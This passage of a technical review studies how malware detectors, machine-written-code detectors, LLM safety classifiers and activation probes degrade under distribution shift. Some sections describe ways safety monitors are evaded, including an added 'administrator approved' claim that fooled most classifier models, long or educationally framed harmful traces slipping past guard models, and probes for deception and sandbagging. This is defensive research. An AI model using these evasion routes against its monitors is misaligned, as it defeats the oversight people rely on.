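Most of this analysis covered only the five largest of 177 families, so it was more likely to produce an explanation based on a few families. However, performance fell in much the same way on the reduced data as on the full data. The two families were also not entirely new. Haque and colleagues list both among the ten families present in every year of their data up to 2024, and found that Dnotua's features changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. A family can therefore reduce performance by becoming more common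 or by changing, as well as by appearing for the first time.

When malware becomes more varied, P(X | Y) changes, so the correction for label shift would not help. If a family already in the training data becomes a larger share of malware, the situation resembles the two-style example, and reweighting the training data by family could help. If the family is missing from the training data, there is no overlap, so there are no examples of it to reweight.

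The low false positive rates in *LAMDA* suggest that benign apps mostly stayed on the benign side of the detector's boundary, although in *McNdroid* their features changed more after 2013 than those of malware, especially in the function-call graphs. A change in features causes errors only if it moves apps across that boundary.

Joyce and colleagues tested detection on malware from 75 families that were absent from the training data. The area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.899, and they conclude that detection clearly gets worse for new families. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the share of malware in the test set also fell, from 50% to 0.9%. If recall stayed at 94.5% and the false positive rate at 1%, that change alone would reduce precision from 99% to 46%. Measuring recall on the new families at the same threshold would show whether detection gets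 worse.

### Detecting machine-written code

Each new generator changes what machine-written code looks like, so a detector trained on older models can lose recall even if programmers use AI as often as before. If the base-rate formula still uses the old recall, it then underestimates the share of machine-written code, as it did for new kinds of harm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written code, and its recall falls from 95% to 60% when a company switches models. If the true share is 30%, the formula would give about 18%.

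A recent competition, SemEval-2026 Task 13, tested how well detectors of machine-written code transfer to unfamiliar code. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that the training set for the main task had 500,000 samples, 52% of them machine-written. The samples were short solutions to algorithmic problems, about 91% of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test set added Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as research and production code.

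Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned UniXcoder, a language model pretrained on code. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 99.3 on the validation set and 84.5 on the test set. If the classes are about equal in size and the errors fall evenly on both, the error rate rose from under 1% to about 15%.

Chauhan and Nur had tried to prevent such a loss. They trained the detector to give the same answer when they removed the names from a program, and they randomly deleted parts of the code. This should make it rely less on the vocabulary of particular programs or generators. The overall test score doesn't separate the remaining loss due to new languages from that due to new kinds of program. It doesn't isolate the effect of a new generator either. That would require human-written and machine-written solutions to the same problems,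 in familiar languages, with only the model changed.

In another part of the competition, detectors had to identify whether a human or one of ten model families wrote each program. Chauhan and Nur report that ordinary fine-tuning reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 8.6. Since 88.4% of the samples were human-written, a classifier that always answered "human" would have the same accuracy and a macro F1 of about 8.5 over the eleven classes. The fine-tuned detector had apparently learned almost nothing about the generators. Unequal class sizes caused this failure, not shift, but it would make new generators hard to track.

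*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports that the competition also included code written jointly by people and models, and code altered to hide its origin. Joint authorship makes the label uncertain. If a programmer rewrites half of a model's suggestion, datasets may have different rules for whether the result counts as machine-written. Moving between datasets that label it differently involves concept shift, even if the code is the same.

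The base rate of AI-written code outside competitions is also unclear. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) searched about 321,000 commits in popular C and C++ repositories for signs of AI use, such as a tool listed as co-author, and found them in 2.2%. Many programmers leave no such sign, so the true share is surely higher. It also cites measurements of 20–30% for major open-source projects. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 30% at a base rate of 2.2%, and 86% at 25%.

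### Finding vulnerabilities in machine-written code

Most vulnerability detectors are trained on code written by people but are increasingly used on code written by models. Three things could change at once: how often the code contains mistakes (the base rate), the style in which the same mistake is written, and the kinds of mistakes made.

Experiments that hold the programming task fixed and vary only the author seem to be very rare. In September 2026, Farhad and Dass still listed it as an open question whether detectors trained on human-written code work on machine-written functions. Elsewhere they write that recent work has shown such detectors may not generalise, but they cite the study that introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that contains only human-written code.

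Their own dataset makes a first test possible. It has 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits with signs of AI use, and it labels 7.2% of them vulnerable. But running a detector on *LLMVul* and comparing its score with the one on BigVul would not isolate the effect of the author:

- **Labels.** BigVul's labels come from security patches. In *LLMVul*, a function counts as vulnerable if at least two of three pattern-based tools flag it, and as safe if none does. A detector could score badly simply because it disagrees with the tools.
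- **Projects.** A single project supplies 29% of the functions in *LLMVul*, and a detector may do badly on unfamiliar projects whoever wrote the code.
- **Tools and models.** Claude Code accounts for 66% of the functions and ChatGPT for 1.4%, so the result would mostly describe one tool. The name of the tool also doesn't identify the model behind it.

The labels are the most serious problem. Two people checked 100 of the functions that the tools had flagged and agreed well with each other, but checking only flagged functions can't reveal vulnerabilities that the tools missed. The tools could have missed many. Farhad and Dass cite a study of 3,500 machine-written programs in which six static analysis tools together found only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that formal verification had proved. Manual review of all the code avoids this dependence on tools. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and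 Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses such a review of 1,080 samples written by GPT-4o to check two rule-based tools, CodeQL and Semgrep. Researchers could use the same labels to test trained detectors.

A better experiment would work like this:

1. Choose several thousand programming tasks from real projects, each with a fixed function signature and the surrounding code.
2. For each task, obtain one version from a programmer working without AI and one from each of several models, including models released after the detector's training data.
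3. Label every version in the same way, using tests that try to trigger a flaw and reviewers who don't know who wrote the code.
4. Run the detector with one fixed threshold and compare its recall and false positive rate for each author.
5. Repeat the comparison for each type of flaw.

If only the base rate differs, recall and the false positive rate will be the same for all authors. If recall differs even for the same type of flaw, style is a likely cause. If recall differs overall but not within each type of flaw, the models probably make a different mix of mistakes, and weighting the results by type of flaw should remove the gap.

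The experiment would need many tasks. With 400 vulnerable functions from each author and a recall near 50%, the difference in recall between two authors would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If about 7% of functions are vulnerable, as in *LLMVul*, collecting that many would take around 5,600 tasks. Planting flaws would reduce the number of tasks, but planted flaws may not resemble the ones that programmers and models introduce by accident.

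### Authors who react to the detector

Malware authors have a reason to change code that detectors catch. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that avoids analysis by disguising its manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components. The malware that keeps spreading will tend to be the kind that current detectors miss, so using a detector can change the target population.

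*EMBER2024* gives an idea of how much evasion can reduce a detector's performance. It includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. When these replaced the ordinary test malware, the AUROC of a LightGBM detector fell from 0.997 to 0.954, and for PDF files alone from 0.988 to 0.780. Neither the share of malware nor its age is likely to explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and the files come from the same 64 weeks as the training and test data.

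Most programmers who use AI don't care whether a detector recognises their code. Their code changes because they switch tools and companies release new models. Students and job applicants who want to hide their use of AI are an exception, so the competition's altered code is the more relevant test for them.

This difference affects how quickly developers can update a detector. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus products' verdicts on new malware settle only after about a year, so a detector may have to work without reliable labels for the malware it is most likely to miss. With a new code generator, anyone with access can produce thousands of examples on the day of its release, each with a correct label for authorship. But finding out whether those examples contain vulnerabilities is as slow as it is for human-written code.

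## How do safety classifiers handle outputs unlike those they were trained on?

Safety classifiers face the same problem as detectors of machine-written code, because developers often train a guard model on the answers of some language models and then use it on those of others. The outputs that a safety classifier judges can change in four ways:

- A new language model writes them.
- They take a new form, such as a reasoning trace (the working that some models write before their answer) or a tool call (a command with which an AI agent sends an email or edits a file).
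- They come from real conversations instead of synthetic ones.
- The classifier's own scores decide which outputs remain.

### From answers to reasoning traces

In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same guard models on answers and on reasoning traces. They put questions from four safety datasets to four reasoning models and collected 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of each harmful. Three experts labelled every item. The table shows F1 for five combinations of guard model and generator, and the recall that each F1 implies.

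| Guard model | Generator | F1, answers | F1, traces | Implied recall, answers | Implied recall, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | Grok-3 | 44.7 | 29.3 | 29–40% | 17–21% |
| WildGuard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9 | 21.4 | 37–58% | 12–14% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3 | 3.5 | 12–14% | 2% |
| LlamaGuard-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 37.3 | 24–32% | 23–30% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 | 29.5 | 17–21% | 17–21% |

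The ranges follow from the definition of F1. If half the items are harmful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

For a classifier that does no worse than chance, F lies between 0 and R, so recall lies between F1 / (2 − F1) and F1 / (2 − 2F1), with F1 written as a fraction.

WildGuard caught at least 37% of Claude's harmful answers but at most 14% of its harmful traces, so its F1 dropped at least partly because it missed more harmful items. LlamaGuard-3 seems to do about as well on Gemini's traces as on its answers, but it missed about four in five harmful items in both. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than any guard model in the table. These detection rates are approximate because the proportion of harmful items may vary between generators.

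### Length, framing and policy

Traces are much longer than answers. Some exceed 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while most answers in the usual test sets have fewer than 500. To test whether length matters, Li and colleagues split 200 traces into 100-token pieces and flagged a trace if the guard model flagged any piece. This raised LlamaGuard-4's F1 from 50.7 to 76.7 and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3. The guard models and labels stayed the same, so much of the loss on long traces must come from judging too much text at once.

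Length can't explain the results for Claude, whose traces had a median of only 182 tokens. Even among traces of up to 128 tokens, the guard models caught 4% to 36% of the harmful ones. Claude's traces often presented dangerous information as medical or workplace-safety education. Guard models trained mostly on openly harmful answers would have seen few examples like these.

The definition of harm may also have changed. In their main test set, Li and colleagues count a trace as harmful even if it only hints at a dangerous method without enough detail to carry it out. A guard model trained under a narrower policy would pass such traces, an example of concept shift. Some evidence comes from general-purpose models given either LlamaGuard-3's instructions or new ones written for this test set. With the new instructions, F1 rose by 8 to 15 points for GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-3.1. Gemma-3's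 F1 fell by 8 points on traces from open models and 23 on traces from commercial ones. The new instructions also ask for a step-by-step analysis, so the gains don't come from the definition alone.

A comparison with GuardReasoner gives a rough idea of how much training on traces helps. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but it was trained on prompts and answers. The researchers' own classifier, ReasoningShield, starts from the same small Llama models and is trained in the same two stages, but on 7,000 traces. On traces, the 3-billion-parameter versions averaged F1 scores of 80.0 for GuardReasoner and 89.6 for ReasoningShield. Part of this gap probably also comes from policy, since only ReasoningShield's training labels follow the definitions used in the test.

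Transfer in the opposite direction, from traces to answers, worked better. ReasoningShield averaged 85.0 on two public sets of answers, compared with 80.1 for WildGuard, which was trained on answers. One possible reason is that long traces usually contain passages that read like an answer, but answers seldom contain the false starts and changes of mind found in traces.

### From text to actions

Agents' actions depart further from ordinary answers. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on ATBench, which contains long records of agents using tools, and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each case. The table gives the F1 scores.

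| Classifier | Trained to judge | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Prompts and answers | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Prompts and answers | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

On a balanced test set, an F1 of 7 to 8 would mean a recall of about 4%. PolicyGuard-4B has the highest score on the benchmark closest to its training and the lowest on agent records, so specialised training doesn't guarantee transfer. The better scores on ATBench also need cautious reading, because if half its records are unsafe, a classifier that flagged every record would have an F1 of 66.7, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's.

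The guard models' confidence scores were little help in detecting these failures. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error of 2% to 9% on prompts and answers but 40% to 49% on the three new benchmarks. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore have missed many of the model's mistakes.

Pham and colleagues then retrained this small model on 1,000 safety cases, each written in up to five forms: a prompt, an answer, a conversation, and the records of one agent or several. Its average F1 on the three benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 68.7, while its scores on prompts and answers changed by at most about one point. Ordinary training on the same examples, without the added objectives that reward consistent verdicts and calibrated confidence, raised the average to 55.7, so a lack of suitable examples explains much of the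 original failure. However, the training set included agent records, so the retrained model had already seen the general type of data in ATBench, though not its format or content.

An action can also be harmful without containing any harmful text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested LlamaGuard-3-8B on two sets of violations by agents. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in a hand-made set of tool calls and 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with false positive rates of 9% and 10%. Form alone is unlikely to explain the lower recall on AgentDojo, because its items are short instructions in plain English, which should be more familiar to a guard model than tool calls. Many of these instructions, such as a request to send money, are violations only because the user never asked for them. The recall on AgentDojo is uncertain by about eight percentage points because the test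 had only 35 goals.

Ray isolated this problem with 123 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same tool call and the same instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, which made the call unauthorised. A classifier that saw only the call would have to score both cases the same, so leaving out the source of an instruction causes concept shift, much as leaving out a function's callers does. Ray also tested general-purpose models that were shown the source. One with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Some models barely use the source even when it is supplied. One with 3 billion parameters scored 56% on the same measure because it gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs.

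### A new generator

ReasoningShield was trained on traces from four open models and tested on traces from those models and four commercial ones. The table compares it with general-purpose models that were given the same instructions but were not trained on traces.

| Classifier | F1, open models' traces | F1, commercial models' traces | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8 | 81.4 | 10.4 |
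| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 80.2 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-3.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 73.7 | 51.3 | 22.4 |

Every classifier did worse on the commercial traces, so most of ReasoningShield's drop probably doesn't come from its training on open models. The commercial traces may be harder to classify, or a smaller share of them may be harmful. Over the whole test set, ReasoningShield had a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 10%. With those rates fixed, F1 would be 91.8 if 52% of the traces were harmful and 81.4 if 23% were. Overall, 44% of the traces are harmful, so a difference in that share could account for much of the drop.

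Training on open models may matter more when the questions are also unfamiliar. On questions from the two datasets used in training, ReasoningShield's F1 was on average 8.5 points lower for commercial traces, compared with 6.1 for Qwen. On questions from two other datasets, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, it was 21.0 points lower, compared with 11.7 for Qwen. Each group contains few harmful traces, so the pattern is only suggestive.

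Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found much smaller losses. Their detector reads a language model's internal activations as the model writes an answer. They tested whether labelled answers from one model could train a detector for another, using three models of about 8 billion parameters and questions from the S-Eval safety benchmark. The table shows F1 on completed answers for TRACE and for Kelp, an earlier detector that also uses activations.

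| Detector for | Training answers from | TRACE | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen | Llama | 91.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | InternLM | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama | Llama | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama | Qwen | 95.2 | 77.9 |
| Llama | InternLM | 94.4 | 60.5 |
| InternLM | InternLM | 92.5 | 90.6 |
| InternLM | Qwen | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| InternLM | Llama | 88.7 | 89.3 |

TRACE lost at most 3.8 points here, and at most 5.4 points when the detector had to judge answers while the model was still writing them. This is good evidence that labelled answers can be reused, but it doesn't test moving a finished classifier, because Garg and colleagues trained a new detector for each target model. They ran the borrowed answers through that model and trained the detector on its activations.

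Kelp's results are less reassuring. Its worst score, 60.5, is slightly below the 62 that a detector would get by flagging every answer. A badly placed threshold may be responsible, since the same detector scored 86.6 when it judged each answer by the highest value reached during the answer instead of the value at the end.

The study also includes WildGuard, a text-based guard model that was not retrained. It raised almost no false alarms on S-Eval, but its F1 scores imply that it caught only about 5% of Qwen's harmful answers, 7% of InternLM's and 20% of Llama's. On questions from WildGuard's own benchmark, it caught about 41%, 25% and 35% respectively. A fixed classifier's recall can therefore vary a lot between generators, even on the same questions. The low recall and near-absence of false alarms on S-Eval suggest that WildGuard also applies a narrower definition of harm than that benchmark's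 labels do.

### What makes a transfer easy?

The S-Eval test changed the generator but kept the same benchmark, so any cue in the questions, or in the way annotators applied the policy, could carry over from one generator to another. The share of harmful answers was also fairly similar across the test sets, ranging from 39% for InternLM to 53% for Qwen.

Refusals are probably one such cue. Garg and colleagues had the three models answer the test questions again and looked for stock phrases such as "I can't". For the S-Eval questions that had originally received a safe answer, these phrases appeared in 50% of InternLM's new answers, 56% of Qwen's and 85% of Llama's. Models word their refusals similarly, so a detector that mostly separates refusals from other answers should transfer well between them. It would be less useful for judging a helpful answer that is slightly unsafe.

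Classifiers meant to judge answers may also use the question as a cue. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that this can inflate their scores. In an ordinary dataset, some questions get mostly harmful answers and others mostly safe ones, so a classifier can do well without examining the answer. When Kadadekar kept only questions with both a safe and a harmful answer, the accuracy of predictions from the question alone fell to near chance.

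Classifying the answers was much harder in this matched data. Linear classifiers trained on text embeddings of the answers had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 on BeaverTails and 0.73 to 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF. At most about 5% of the safe answers began with a stock refusal, so that cue was largely missing as well. TRACE's AUROC on S-Eval was 0.98 to 0.995. The detectors differ too much for a direct comparison, but TRACE can use both cues, because a model's activations during an answer also carry information about the question.

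A harder test of transfer would pair a harmful answer with a safe one to the same question, exclude refusals, and take both answers from a model whose outputs were not in the classifier's training data. A classifier that stayed accurate on this test could not be relying on the question or on refusals.

### From synthetic text to live traffic

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers largely on synthetic conversations. Cunningham et al. report a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic, which shows that false alarms are rare but is much weaker evidence of how well the classifiers catch harmful requests.

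If a classifier refuses a share m of traffic and the base rate of harmful requests is π, its recall can't exceed m/π and its precision can't exceed π/m. At a refusal rate of 0.05% and a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier would miss at least half of the harmful requests. At a base rate of 0.01%, it could catch all of them, but at least four in five refusals would be mistakes. Without knowing the base rate, we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

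Pham and colleagues report that the small Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' prompts to a chatbot, and 85.2 on WildGuard's more artificial test prompts. About 44% of WildGuard's prompts are harmful, compared with 7.1% of ToxicChat's. As a rough comparison, if recall was 80% on both, the WildGuard score implies a false positive rate of 6.1%. With the same recall and false positive rate, F1 on ToxicChat would be about 62. The actual score was well above that, so the model seems to have raised false alarms less often on real prompts, perhaps because test designers deliberately include harmless prompts that look dangerous.

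Agents may not show the same pattern. Pham and colleagues warn that the synthetic records in their training set may be simpler than those of real systems, where tools, memory and feedback from the environment vary widely.

### When the classifier selects the outputs

A system can use a safety classifier to choose between outputs, for example by generating n answers to a prompt, giving each a suspicion score and showing the user the least suspicious one. This selection creates a covariate shift whose importance weights can be calculated exactly.

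Let G(s) be the share of ordinary outputs with a suspicion score of s or lower. An output with score s is kept only if the other n − 1 all score higher, which has probability [1 − G(s)]^(n−1). Any of the n outputs could be the one kept, so the weight is

w(s) = n [1 − G(s)]^(n−1)

This assumes that no two outputs have the same score. The weight is n for the least suspicious outputs and close to zero for the most suspicious. Overlap always holds, because the system can only keep an output that the generator produced.

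Reweighting still wastes most of the labelled data. The second moment of the weights is n² / (2n − 1), or about 8.3 for n = 16, so 1,000 labelled outputs would give an effective sample size of about 121. In practice the estimate could be worse than this suggests, because it depends on harmful outputs with very low suspicion scores, and a random sample may contain none.

Suppose 1% of outputs are bad. Nine tenths of these score above every good output, so the classifier recognises them easily. The remaining tenth, 0.1% of all outputs, score below every good output. The output kept is then bad if at least one of the n comes from this tenth, or if all n come from the easily recognised group:

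bad share = 1 − 0.999ⁿ + 0.009ⁿ

The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the result if the classifier instead gives the remaining tenth the same range of scores as good outputs.

| Outputs to choose from | Bad share if a tenth of bad outputs look safest | Bad share if that tenth look like ordinary good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
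| 16 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

When a system picks the output its classifier scores as safest, choosing between two outputs removes most of the bad ones, whether the bad outputs the classifier misses look ordinary or exceptionally safe. Choosing from more than two makes no further difference if the missed outputs look ordinary, but it steadily increases harm if they look exceptionally safe. AUROC would be a poor warning of this harm, since it is 0.90 in the harmful case and 0.95 in the other. The harm depends on the error rate among the very lowest scores. If a fraction f of bad outputs look safest, choosing from n outputs is no better than choosing at random once n reaches about 1/f.

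Researchers call the same effect over-optimisation when it happens with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Stronger selection keeps raising the score, but beyond some point the quality the score is meant to measure declines. Training can shift outputs further than choosing among n of them can, because it changes the generator and can make very rare outputs common. The weights are then no longer capped at n, and overlap may fail in practice.

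Harmful outputs that look safe are easier to find for some classifiers than for others. Ray took 35 attack instructions and added to each a short claim that an administrator had approved the action. This clearly increased the share of attacks missed by eight of the eleven language models used as classifiers, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The fixed text did not fool Claude Opus 4.5, but the model missed 28 percentage points more of the held-out attacks when Ray used its own scores to choose the best of several texts. That figure exaggerates the general effect, because the test used only attacks that the model had originally caught, so the number missed could only rise.

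Blocking also affects which harmful outputs get through, as it does with malware. Running the same classifier again on the harmful outputs it missed would catch none of them, and a second classifier may have lower recall on them than usual if it relies on similar cues.

Blocking an agent's tool call can change what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without a classifier that blocked suspicious tool calls. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the classifier, and in 5 only with it. With a second classifier that blocked far fewer calls, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences are random, because repeated runs didn't give identical results. But an agent may try another call after one is blocked, so error rates measured without blocking may not hold once the classifier is in use.

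## Do classifiers that read a model's internal activations transfer better?

A language model has to interpret much of a prompt's meaning before answering, so its activations may represent a harmful request similarly however the user words it. A probe that relies on this representation could transfer better than a classifier that starts from the text. But training doesn't guarantee that a probe will rely on it. Fomin's probes lost about eight points of AUROC on datasets kept out of training, so probes can learn shortcuts too.

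### From many tokens to one score

A language model computes a list of numbers xⱼ, called activations, for every token j at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations that labelled prompts produce at a chosen layer. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. The simplest probe is logistic regression, which gives each token a score w · xⱼ, where w is a list of learned weights, and combines these scores into one for the prompt. The model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

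How a probe combines token scores matters most when prompts vary in length. Suppose an attack spans 20 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a combined score above 0.

| Rule for combining scores | Attack in a 100-token prompt | Attack in a 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Attention, with 1,000 times the weight on attack tokens | 5.0 | −0.9 |
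| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest mean of any 10 consecutive tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean dilutes the attack until nothing is left of it. An attention probe learns a second set of numbers, q, which decide how much each token counts:

score = Σ exp(q · xⱼ) (w · xⱼ) / Σ exp(q · xⱼ)

A thousandfold weight gives the attack nearly all the influence in the short prompt but 2% in the long prompt. Training a probe only on short prompts does not push it to learn a larger weight.

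Harmless text can't lower the maximum, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others, the probe flags 0.01% of harmless 100-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. The last rule in the table, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced for probes, is a compromise. One odd token seldom raises the mean of a whole window above the threshold, and text outside the window can't dilute an attack inside it.

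### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify users' prompts, not the model's answers. The team trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The long test prompts included whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

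| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and in use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within a rolling 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

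Unlike the probe in the example, these probes first pass each token through a small neural network, but they fail in the same ways. A probe that uses an attention average misses most long attacks, and replacing the average with a maximum after training makes it flag nearly half of the harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling window does nearly as well without that training, missing 3.0% of long attacks compared with 1.3%. The 3.0% is consistent with 7 misses among 231 attacks, so the difference is only a few prompts.

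This is an example of the lack of overlap described in the first section. The source contains no very long prompts, so reweighting it could not have helped. The rolling window works because it assumes that a harmful passage is equally harmful whatever surrounds it. That assumption suits attacks contained in one passage, but the rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation, compared with 36% for the attention probe.

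An overall score can hide failures like these. Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe has a weighted error of 3.5% and the rolling-window probe 2.6%, although the attention probe misses 88% of long attacks.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is cheap enough to run on every prompt, and a language model can classify the prompts for which the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on that score. The probe passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts sent to Flash (about 3%, according to an appendix), the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. A cascade of this kind could have a lower error than Flash alone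 at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars overlap widely and the researchers chose the best setting using the test results. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model did better than either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

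However, a cascade only corrects a probe's mistakes when the probe's score is uncertain. If an attention probe gives a long attack the same low score as a harmless prompt, the attack never reaches the language model.

### From synthetic training data to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested a different shift, using probes trained to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a classifier could sort by a few telltale words. The test data came from six other datasets, five of them natural, and included medical notes, posts about mental health and people's attempts to provoke a chatbot.

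The probes, which read Llama-3.3-70B's activations, transferred well. The best one averaged an AUROC above 0.95 across four datasets, measured on the parts that the researchers used to choose between designs. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have scored well partly because they matched how GPT-4o labels high stakes. The researchers also left out ambiguous cases, which a deployed probe would have to classify.

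At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, only 30% of those it flagged would be high-stakes. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset to the training data noticeably improved AUROC.

The designs also ranked differently here. Attention and plain averaging did well, while taking the maximum was less reliable. These conversations were much shorter than the Gemini prompts, and the stakes often depended on the whole text, so averaging was less likely to dilute the signal.

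Synthetic data can also harm probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails plus variants written by GPT-4o-mini. Modest numbers of variants helped about as much as doubling the real emails. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Adding many harmless emails instead raised AUROC by 0.045 on the same email collection but only 0.012 on text messages.

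### Choosing which directions a probe may use

A probe with thousands of inputs can separate its training examples in many ways, but only some of them also work on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to identify those in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-played deception to classify answers from Llama-3.1-8B as honest or deceptive, then tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

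Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples at either extreme, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs and trained a probe on those alone.

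| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading reports, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The restriction closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on one dataset and 25% on the other. On the third dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. The 19 directions with the most variation did clearly worse on both datasets in the table, so the improvement doesn't come merely from using fewer directions.

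The last row shows that the source data contained a usable cue for sandbagging, but nothing in the source labels favoured it. The directions the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set. As in the example of layout and topic, the labels gave no reason to prefer one cue, but here the language model's general knowledge supplied one. The method is still far from reliable. An AUROC of 0.662 is poor, no direction was rated above 6, and the study covers only one model and one source dataset.

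### A simulated model update

A model update also changes a probe's input. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* tested probes that detect toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models. Their AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, after a drift that the paper describes as about 1 degree.

The study didn't update any model. It simulated an update by adding random noise ε to each embedding z, which has a length of 1, and then rescaling the result to length 1. According to the formula, each coordinate of ε has a standard deviation of 0.02. An embedding has 896 coordinates, so the length of the noise is about

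0.02 × √896 = 0.6

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. The angle would be 1 degree if the whole noise vector had a length of 0.02, but the paper's signal-to-noise calculation multiplies 0.02² by 896, which fits 31 degrees.

A second result is harder to explain. In another version of the test, the study added the same vector, σv, to every embedding. A linear probe's score then becomes

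w · (z + σv) = w · z + σ(w · v)

Every score moves by the same amount, so apart from a small effect of the rescaling, the ranking stays the same and AUROC should hardly change. Yet the reported AUROC falls to about 0.5 for every kind of drift. The code may not match the formulas. According to the paper, real updates may behave differently, and the size of real drift is unknown.

### Real model updates

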